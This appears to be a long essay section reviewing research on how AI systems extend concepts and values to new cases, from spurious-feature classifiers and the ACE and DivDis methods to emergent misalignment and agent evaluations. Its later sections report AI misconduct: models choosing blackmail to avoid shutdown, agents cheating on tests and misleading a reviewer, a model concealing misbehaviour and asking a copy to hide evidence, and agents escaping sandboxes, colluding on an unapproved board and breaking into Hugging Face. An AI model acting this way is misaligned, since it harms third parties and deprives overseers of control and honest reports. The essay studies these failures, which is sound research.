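Armstrong's example of a classifier that labels animals as wolves when there is snow in the picture comes from a 2016 experiment by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues. As Shah and colleagues recount, Ribeiro's team caused this deliberately by training the classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf was in snow.

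Medical researchers have run into the same problem in data where nobody planted it. One group found that its skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. Another found that a pneumonia classifier reported pneumonia more often in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a similar problem in chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients have already been treated with a thin chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain and then do badly on patients who have not been treated yet.

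These developers' pursuit of accuracy led them to the shortcut. A ruler is probably informative, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. A classifier that ignored rulers might therefore score lower on pictures from the same clinic, even though it would be much more useful to somebody photographing a mole at home. In such cases, extending the concept better can slightly reduce ordinary performance.

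Adding varied data would help here too, but Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment. If developers can't do this reliably for photographs, they will find it much harder for everything else that stays constant during training, such as the absence of a pandemic.

### Captioned faces and pairs of digits

Aligned AI's approach does not require anyone to list the possible changes in advance. Its HappyFaces benchmark uses the captioned faces that Armstrong described to Filan, and adds unlabelled pictures in which face and caption sometimes disagree. A successful algorithm produces one classifier for faces and another for captions, and someone can then choose between them.

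The unlabelled images determine which features the algorithm can separate. In Armstrong's double-digit example, the algorithm can learn separate classifiers for the top and bottom digits only if some unlabelled images show two different digits.

Whoever collects the unlabelled data therefore influences which ambiguities the algorithm can discover. Collecting unlabelled data is less demanding than labelling every case, but it still requires examples of the new situation, and nobody has examples from a world in which AI has separated happiness from everything that usually goes with it.

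### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied this idea to the game, using the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). The procedure had six steps:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right, and recorded which situations brought a reward and which did not. Each record contained the last two images of the game and a strip of grey shades that encoded the agent's action.
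2. The agent then explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins. It moved mainly to the right and saved its images from the first 50 time-steps, without receiving any reward.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old records and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right end of the level, and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. ACE could then show a person two pictures, each with a high score under one candidate, and the person would pick the one that showed the intended goal.
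5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time-steps on new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.
6. The experimenters tested it on 50,000 further levels.

A "prudent" version skipped the question in the fourth step and maximised the average of the two candidates. For comparison, the experimenters tested the standard agent and a baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

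| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues report that the ACE agent turned back for coins that the standard agent had passed. It also jumped straight to a coin near some monsters, where the standard agent got stuck trying to get past them. This is good evidence that ACE changed the agent's goal. The extra training was only 0.05% as long as the standard agent's 200 million steps.

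But it is not a complete solution even to CoinRun, since the best agent missed the coin on more than a quarter of the levels. The experimenters give no score for an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many misses came from a poor goal rather than a lack of skill. They also give only one score for each agent, without the spread across training runs.

The paper's claim to use no new reward information is true of the prudent agent but not of the best agent, because a person told that agent which goal was right. ACE found the candidate goals and a human chose between them, which is the division of labour that the formal results suggest.

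The paper does not report the retrained agents' scores on the original levels, so it is unclear whether extending the goal made the agent more capable in general. A developer who wanted only performance could more simply put some randomly placed coins in the training levels, which works without a new algorithm. ACE would be more useful to a developer who can observe the new situation but cannot score what happens there.

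The company produced the CoinRun scores itself. Armstrong and colleagues described ACE as proprietary and did not publish how it finds its candidates, so outsiders could not have repeated the experiment from the paper. A fuller account of the algorithm appeared in 2025, but it shares Armstrong and other authors with the CoinRun paper and tests ACE on images and text, so it is not an independent replication.

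### Training two classifiers to disagree

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train two classifiers, called heads, that share most of a network. Both heads must classify the labelled pictures correctly. The algorithm then selects the unlabelled pictures on which the heads already disagree most, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those pictures.

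Suppose one head gives a picture of a face a 60% probability of being "sad", and the other gives it a 70% probability of being "happy". Multiplying these gives a disagreement score of 0.42. An ordinary smiling face with the caption "happy", which both heads call "happy" with 95% probability, scores 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The algorithm picks the highest-scoring pictures and treats "sad" as the correct label for the first head and "happy" as the correct label for the second. It does the same for disagreements in the other direction. This can turn small differences between the heads into two distinct concepts.

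The user has to tell the algorithm the minimum number of disagreements to expect. Suppose 15% of the unlabelled pictures are smiling faces marked "sad" and 5% are unsmiling faces marked "happy". If the user guesses that at least 10% of pictures are mixed, split evenly between the two kinds, the algorithm picks three of each kind from a batch of 64. This works because a batch contains about three unsmiling faces marked "happy" on average. If the user guesses 50%, the algorithm picks 16 of each kind, and most of the pictures it treats as unsmiling faces marked "happy" will actually be of other kinds.

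The experiments confirmed that ACE's performance depends on the guessed rate of disagreement. Daniels and colleagues tested it on six sets of images, text or simple points, with disagreements in 10% to 100% of the unlabelled cases. A guess of 10% gave the best results of any method when the true figure was 10%. A guess of 50% gave the best results when the true figure was 50% or more, but poor results below that. The researchers suggest a way to estimate the figure without labels, but concede that their threshold is somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

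The last experiment involves a small version of wireheading. An AI system acts, several sensors report whether the outcome was good, and the system sometimes tampers with the sensors to hide a bad outcome. The task is to distinguish real successes from faked ones, using labels only from cases without tampering. A specialised method that looks for evidence of tampering did best on both benchmarks. ACE came within one percentage point of it on one benchmark and beat the standard baselines on the other.

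Here the algorithm didn't need a person to choose between its two classifiers. The experimenters assumed that the system never tampers when the outcome really is good. So whenever the classifiers disagree, the one that reports failure must be tracking the outcome and the other the sensors. Armstrong has hoped for a general way to recognise wireheading without referring to anyone's values. This experiment shows that a modest assumption about tampering is enough to do this in a simple case, although the method would fail if the system sometimes tampered after real successes.

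### Diversify, then disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn published a similar method, DivDis, in 2022. In their running example, a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. DivDis also trains several heads that agree on the labelled pictures. On the unlabelled ones, it makes their answers as statistically independent as possible, so that knowing one head's answer helps little in guessing another's. Lee and colleagues chose independence because two heads that always give opposite answers could be relying on the same feature.

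In DivDis, a person chooses a head by labelling the pictures on which the heads differ most, such as a cow in a desert. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments, and in one case a single label was enough. They also showed that a person could choose without labelling anything, by looking at which part of a picture each head relied on.

Their main test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures where waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Researchers usually report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, because a classifier that relies on the background does badly there. Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the labelled pictures, so bird and background always matched. Two ordinary networks trained separately scored 34.8% on the worst combination, and using extra labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%,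 while DivDis scored 82.4%. A developer who trained several ordinary models and picked the best would therefore have gained almost nothing, because all of them would have learned the background.

A test on tissue scans gives a better idea of what a company might want. The task was to detect tumours in scans from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled data. DivDis used 455,954 labelled and 600,030 unlabelled scans and reached 90.4% accuracy, while the best of five rival methods reached 86.7%. A firm that sells to many hospitals needs its product to work in new ones, so it has a direct reason to use such a method. It can also check the result by having pathologists label some of the new scans.

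The DivDis settings that gave the highest accuracy on ordinary labelled pictures also tended to give the highest accuracy on the worst combination in Waterbirds. This is some evidence for a shared ability, because a developer who had already adopted the method could tune it for normal performance and get better generalisation too. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, against 81.1% for a rival method tuned with extra labels.

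The extra computation may put some developers off. Lee and colleagues estimate that each training step takes about twice as long as usual. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) write in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* that an existing way of training models to disagree takes a lot of computation.

In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), a related method called D-BAT coped with labels that matched a misleading feature perfectly, where several earlier methods did no better than ordinary training. But *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT and found such methods highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. Part of the reason, according to Daniels and colleagues, is that DivDis works best when the competing concepts are unrelated in the new data, while D-BAT works best when they always disagree.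 When they ran D-BAT on the standard version of Waterbirds, its average accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. Their DivDis runs scored 67.7% on the worst group, although Lee and colleagues had reported at least 81.0%.

### Waterbirds in 2025 and 2026

The standard version of Waterbirds contains a few exceptions, labelled pictures of birds on an unusual background, and recent work tries to make better use of them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds them by disturbing the inputs of a fully trained model. The model has a general rule for birds on the usual background but has more or less memorised the exceptions, so a disturbance changes its answers on the exceptions far more often. Kumar then gives them more weight in training. *Mind the Tail* (2026) instead examines which pictures to include in a smaller training set.

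| Study | What changed | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels and colleagues | ACE, expecting disagreement on at least 10% of new pictures | 51.1% | 53.9% |
| Daniels and colleagues | ACE, expecting disagreement on at least 50% | 51.1% | 70.9% |
| Kumar | More weight on exceptions found by disturbing the inputs | 57.3% | 80.8% |
| Kumar | More weight on exceptions identified by true group labels | 57.3% | 85.8% |
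| *Mind the Tail* | Controlled mix of birds and backgrounds | 52.3% | 63.7% |

The studies used different set-ups, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that developers can get much of the benefit without labelling backgrounds, at least when the training data contains some exceptions. Kumar's method needs only two extra passes through the model for each training picture, and a developer who wants a more reliable bird classifier could adopt it without knowing about value extrapolation.

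In one of these studies, average accuracy also rose with ACE, from 84.7% to 92.8%. This rise could have come entirely from the pictures of birds on the unusual background, which make up about half of the test set. A gain of 16.2 percentage points on that half, with no gain on the normal pictures, would raise the average by the same 8.1 points. The result is what we would expect from a repaired concept, and it doesn't require any broader improvement in skill.

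*Mind the Tail* also suggests that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. With the same mix of birds and backgrounds, choosing difficult pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of only 52.2%, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0%. The difficult pictures wiped out the gain from the better mix, even though someone trying to improve a model might naturally choose them.

### Which cases to ask about

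A developer who can label only some cases often chooses the ones the model is least certain about. This is called active learning, and it resembles Armstrong's plan for an AI that works until it is uncertain and then asks. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why active learning can fail when the model has learned a shortcut. The model's uncertainty depends on the same shortcut, so it is confident about many cases that it gets wrong. The developer instead labels uncertain cases that the model already gets right, and the model learns little from them.

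Suppose a classifier that relies on the background is shown a duck on a lawn and gives it a 97% probability of being a landbird. If it asks for labels only when its confidence is low, it will not ask about the duck. If the network also has a head that has learned to recognise birds, that head might give a probability of 10%. DivDis would then rank the duck near the top of the images to ask about, because the two heads differ by 87 percentage points, and one label would be strong evidence against the background classifier. An AI that asks only when its own confidence is low needs something like this second head, or it will continue with high confidence in the cases where it most needs to stop.

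## Experiments on how language models extend values to new cases

Suppose a hospital lets a language model manage its waiting list, and the model finds that it can shorten the list by removing anyone who misses one phone call. Researchers have to measure three things: whether the model judges, as most people would, that this defeats the purpose of the list; whether it acts on that judgement and keeps those patients on the list; and whether it still does so after months of training in which shorter lists earned higher scores. A model can make the judgement without acting on it, or act on it at first and stop after the training. The theoretical dispute about motivation is mostly about the step from judging to acting.

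### What the plucked-chicken prompt tested

Armstrong's plucked-chicken test used a single prompt with misleading wording, and it tested only judgement. The prompt also ended with a question about who was correct, which could lead the model to pick a side instead of asking what the creature was.

A proper test would need perhaps a hundred such scenarios, newly written so that no model had seen them in training. Each would need a version with the deciding fact and a version without it, to check that a model doesn't simply question every description, which would make it about as useless as a model that never does. People would have to answer the same questions, since nobody knows how many readers would have thought of a chicken. Testers would also need to include models of several strengths and let them ask for more information.

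If one model fell for the trap in 40 of 100 scenarios and another in 20, the difference would be about three times its standard error. A single prompt can't distinguish two models. Testers could then give the models tools, to see whether they act on their doubts, and finally reward them for finishing quickly.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Comparing many models on existing tests takes fewer resources. In 2024 Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which a gain in general capability passes for a gain in safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ren and colleagues found many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. This could be because more capable models are safer in the ways these benchmarks test, or because the benchmarks measure general capability rather than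 safety.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were meant to measure safety. They found a likely case of the second explanation in BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Its accuracy score ranked models more the way reasoning tests do than the way other bias tests do, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly with one another, so a good result on one is poor evidence about the others.

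*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested judging and acting separately, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. For judging, it used R-Judge, in which a model labels 571 records of AI agents' actions as unsafe or harmless. One of the tests of acting had 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. The paper measured capability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a test ranks the models in the same order as capability does, and −1 would mean the opposite order.

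| What the models had to do | Correlation with capability | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Tell unsafe records from harmless ones | +0.71 (MMLU), +0.49 (GPQA) | 20 |
| Complete retail customer-service tasks | +0.60 | 20 |
| Avoid blackmail and leaking | −0.44 | 21 |
| Avoid blackmail and leaking, larger set of models | −0.16 | 40 |

More capable models were better at recognising unsafe conduct and at doing the kind of work companies sell, but they were no better at avoiding blackmail and leaks, and may have been slightly worse.

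Even the improvement in judging was uneven, since more capable models caught more of the unsafe records but were hardly better at recognizing the harmless ones (the correlation with MMLU there was only 0.16). R-Judge's official score doesn't show this, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 models with usable results.

AgentHarm, another of the tests of acting, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The scores that Wang and colleagues published for 18 models imply a correlation of about −0.1 between telling the records apart and avoiding harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was barely better than chance at judging the records but had the best AgentHarm score. It may have scored well because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted, since such failures also count as safe.

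*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models acting as agents take dangerous options in fields such as cybersecurity. The correlation between safety on this benchmark and a popular measure of general quality was about 0.10.

These studies compare models from different companies, whose safety training may differ as much as their capability, so they can't show what would happen if one company made its model more capable and changed nothing else. Most of the models are also old by now. But the results suggest that in 2024 and 2025, models with better judgement did not reliably behave better.

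### Narrow training that spreads

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

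The insecure code raises the same problem as the captioned faces. Every example fitted the lesson "write code with security holes", but also "deceive the user" and "do harm". The model had to extend one of these lessons, or a mixture, to questions its training did not cover.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect again in GPT-4o but less often in other models. They point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing the results. The misalignment rate was about 20% on those questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein instead had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences, three times each. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to exclude the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning from the comparison.

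One of the sentences was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code would track the person down with a gun.

Of 12 open models, only two showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two consistent models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. It was 0.90 for models fine-tuned on medical data instead.

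Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the increase in a model's rate of bad behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is half of the possible 80 percentage points, so it scores 0.5.

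| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average worsening | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | +0.2 |

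For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly worsened. The fine-tuning method could not reach part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may explain that model's near-zero result.

The two studies may not conflict, because the largest model in the table has 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect. Both studies also used very few training runs per model. If larger models do turn out to be more susceptible, their greater ability to generalise would make bad lessons spread further, and it might do the same for good ones.

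Six of the eight models stayed within two points of their original capability, yet most of those six behaved noticeably worse. A model's behavior can therefore get worse while its capability stays about the same. But these experiments mainly score models' written replies to prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about what the same models would do with tools.

### Which concept a model extends

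Researchers disagree about what the model learns from the bad examples. Some think the examples strengthen a harmful character that the model already has some representation of. Others think the model responds to the intent that the examples imply, and still others think the training process is the cause.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides evidence for a shared concept. It examines three models, one made misaligned with medical data, one with financial data and one with sports data. They gave misaligned answers to 168 prompts on other subjects between 27% and 35% of the time. The researchers then paired 50 of the medical model's misaligned answers with better ones. Fine-tuning had made the financial and sports models favour the bad answers about as much as it had the medical model. What the three models learned was therefore not mainly about medicine, money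 or sport.

But the same concept does not explain every case. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions. The typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one kind of bad behaviour in their own test, most often deception. They also cite a 2025 study in which training on insecure code led mainly to seeking control and violating privacy, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training GPT-4o on insecure code increased deception the most, by 23 percentage points. They suggest that the model may treat writing insecure code without saying so as deceit.

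How a model generalizes from fine-tuning also depends on what it learned beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned the model's answer to that question would be afterwards. This fits the view of optimists about alignment that fine-tuning selects among concepts already in the model, although here it selected bad ones.

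A developer can sometimes change which lesson a model learns by adding a sentence to the training prompts. In inoculation prompting, the developer explicitly asks for the bad behaviour in each training prompt, so the examples also fit the lesson "do what the user asks". This resembles the CoinRun case, where a person's answer identified the right goal for the agent. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Tan and colleagues used the method in 2025 to reduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, though targeted prompts could still bring much of the bad behaviour back.

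Stopping the training early also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of its coding task by step 8 of 40, before its alignment score differed significantly from that of the copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping earlier and still kept at least 90% of the task skill. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules, but found no strong run that behaved better elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well. Both results make sense if much of the harm comes with the last gains on the training data.

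Early stopping costs a company almost nothing, so anyone who knows about the problem seems likely to favor it. But a company could not learn when to stop training from a test of coding skill alone.

### Teaching reasons as well as examples

If a model can learn a broadly harmful lesson from narrow examples, it might also learn a broadly good one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic using fictional scenarios in which a model acting as an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Opus 4 had previously chosen blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic.

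The models showed some awareness of the moral issue. In one sample of its reasoning, a model wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead with the blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced examples in which the AI also explained the ethical reasons for its choice. Later they tried quite different data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

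| Added training | Amount of text (millions of tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 conversations, so the advantage of giving reasons did not come from having more examples.

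The result from the advice data is more interesting because that data contained no cases in which the AI had to act for itself. Training a model to judge other people's dilemmas well still changed how it acted when it faced a dilemma itself. Models trained on the advice data also did better on a broader audit than models trained on either set of similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than later models in very different situations.

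Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, drafting each answer and then rewriting it using the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. So the model could already work out a good answer when given the principles and asked for one, but it needed more training before it acted accordingly. This supports the pessimists' claim that judgement alone is not enough, but it also supports Millidge's view that the missing part can be added with fairly little effort.

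In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which was specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered more of the constitution also behaved better, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it.

Some results suggested that the models' grasp of the lesson depended on details that should not matter, such as whether the AI was called Claude. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Even after training on the documents, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thought and what "you" thought.

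Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests, and has no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never blackmailed anyone in the original evaluation. But Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote new scenarios and found frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

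The improvements also don't show that acting well comes with capability, because Anthropic had changed the newer Claude models' safety training as well as making them more capable. Within the Claude 4 family, the stronger Opus 4 was more prone to these failures than Sonnet 4, which is why the researchers chose Sonnet 4 to write the advice.

### AI systems that repair alignment failures

Capability might help in another way, if AI systems can do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten failures, including deception, flattery, invented claims and privacy violations, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model.

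The researchers defined each failure by three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none of it on another would score zero. They rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general capability, and kept one safety benchmark hidden from the agents.

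The agents' top method scored better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also reduced most of the failures in Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise, which fits the CoinRun results on varied training levels.

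For comparison, 28 human researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap, while the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

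The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used text that the target model had generated itself. As with Sonnet 4 and its advice, the target model could already produce much of the material for improving its behavior.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Using about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score in Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been searching for high scores on that same audit, so the small gap probably overstates how well it did.

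Other automated projects support the same conclusion. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some failures to resist manipulation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

All this counts against a strict version of Armstrong's claim that progress in capability does not help with values. General skill at research, which companies want anyway, evidently helps to fix some alignment failures. But people had already decided what counted as deception or a privacy violation and written tests for it. In Armstrong's terms, humans chose the new goal and the agents found a way to train it into a model. The agents did not have to decide what privacy should mean in situations that no test yet covered.

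The paper's title reflects this limit with the words "well-characterized", which were absent when Anthropic first published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the danger beyond that limit. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check, so automated work on them could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Extending a concept such as suffering to a new kind of mind would be one of these tasks.

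### Pressure to score well

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of teaching principles would survive reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earns reward. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model differently, then applied reinforcement learning to all of them. The versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so scoring well did not conflict with behaving well. The researchers say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in the scoring if its training encouraged that. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents' repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

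Results are less encouraging when the two do conflict in training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that earlier safety training could increase or decrease harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the environment. Domingues and colleagues note in their review that learning to exploit a flawed score can cause emergent misalignment, even when the tasks are harmless. A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may therefore also misbehave in areas unrelated to code.

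The automated researchers were also under such pressure, since their instructions were to raise a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier result. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer (some attempts fell into more than one category). One agent planned to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if the reviewer questioned its data. It could evidently predict the reviewer's objection, and used that prediction to get around it.

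The rate was low, and none of the cheating affected the reported results. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the researchers warn that an agent that tried harder could manipulate the evaluations. Anthropic also reported in April 2026 that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. So results can improve while conduct gets worse, even without further training.

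None of these studies measured whether more capable models resist this pressure better. To find out, researchers could teach models of several sizes the same principles, then train them at length on tasks where cheating earns reward. They would need to look for cheating in the models' behavior as well as ask the models about it.

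## The record of deployed AI agents in 2025 and 2026

When an AI agent cheats to raise its score, it becomes hard to tell how capable the agent is. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR wanted to know the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

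| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | over 270 | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. But someone who looked only at whether Sol's work passed the tests would have seen the highest figure, so Sol's bad conduct would have looked like greater capability.

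An agent can overstep a limit for different reasons. For example, a locksmith who lets himself into a stranger's house may have found a key under the mat and taken it as the owner's permission. He may have known he had no permission but wanted to finish the job. Or his office may have given him the wrong address.

Only the locksmith who took the key as permission clearly failed at value extrapolation, because he extended the concept of permission to a case it doesn't cover. The locksmith who wanted to finish the job understood the concept but ignored it, so he lacked what Carlsmith calls Disposition. The locksmith with the wrong address applied the concept correctly to false information.

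Sol mostly seems to have understood that it wasn't allowed to cheat and cheated anyway. METR saw it conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. An agent that hides what it did probably knows that people would object. METR (2025) had earlier concluded from other systems' written reasoning that they knew their cheating went against the user's intentions. However, METR thinks the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so Sol may have misunderstood what some tasks allowed.

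### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its released products. METR (2026), which investigated the incident with the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of them joined the attack.

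Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on all the exercises, but most believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. The attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", according to the investigators' report as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so days of intrusion did not raise the agents' scores.

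Some agents carried on despite signs in their reasoning that they were probably going too far. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized", noted that it still needed a solution, and continued. This is a fairly clear case of disregarding a limit. An early report in Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true, but an agent that means no harm can still act without permission.

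Another agent came closer to misreading the concept of authorisation. It had paused because its task did not cover Hugging Face's real systems. Then a second agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first concluded that "GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no more right to those systems than the first. People learned the concept in settings where it is usually clear who can grant authorisation, and the first agent extended it badly to one where agents instruct one another.

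The agent could also have been looking for an excuse. One way to tell is to check whether agents also obeyed their peers when doing so was inconvenient. Some waited when a peer asked them to, while others ignored requests to pause.

OpenAI thinks the unapproved communication began with training in which agents worked in teams. The agents then looked for collaborators on tasks they were supposed to do alone. This resembles what Armstrong calls naive generalisation.

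But other agents on the same board judged the attack correctly. One called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Elsewhere, an agent proposed sending a dataset's owner one polite email asking for access, and another agent rejected this as manipulation, although the much more serious break-in was already under way. The agents could evidently apply ethical concepts to this unfamiliar situation, but they did so very unevenly.

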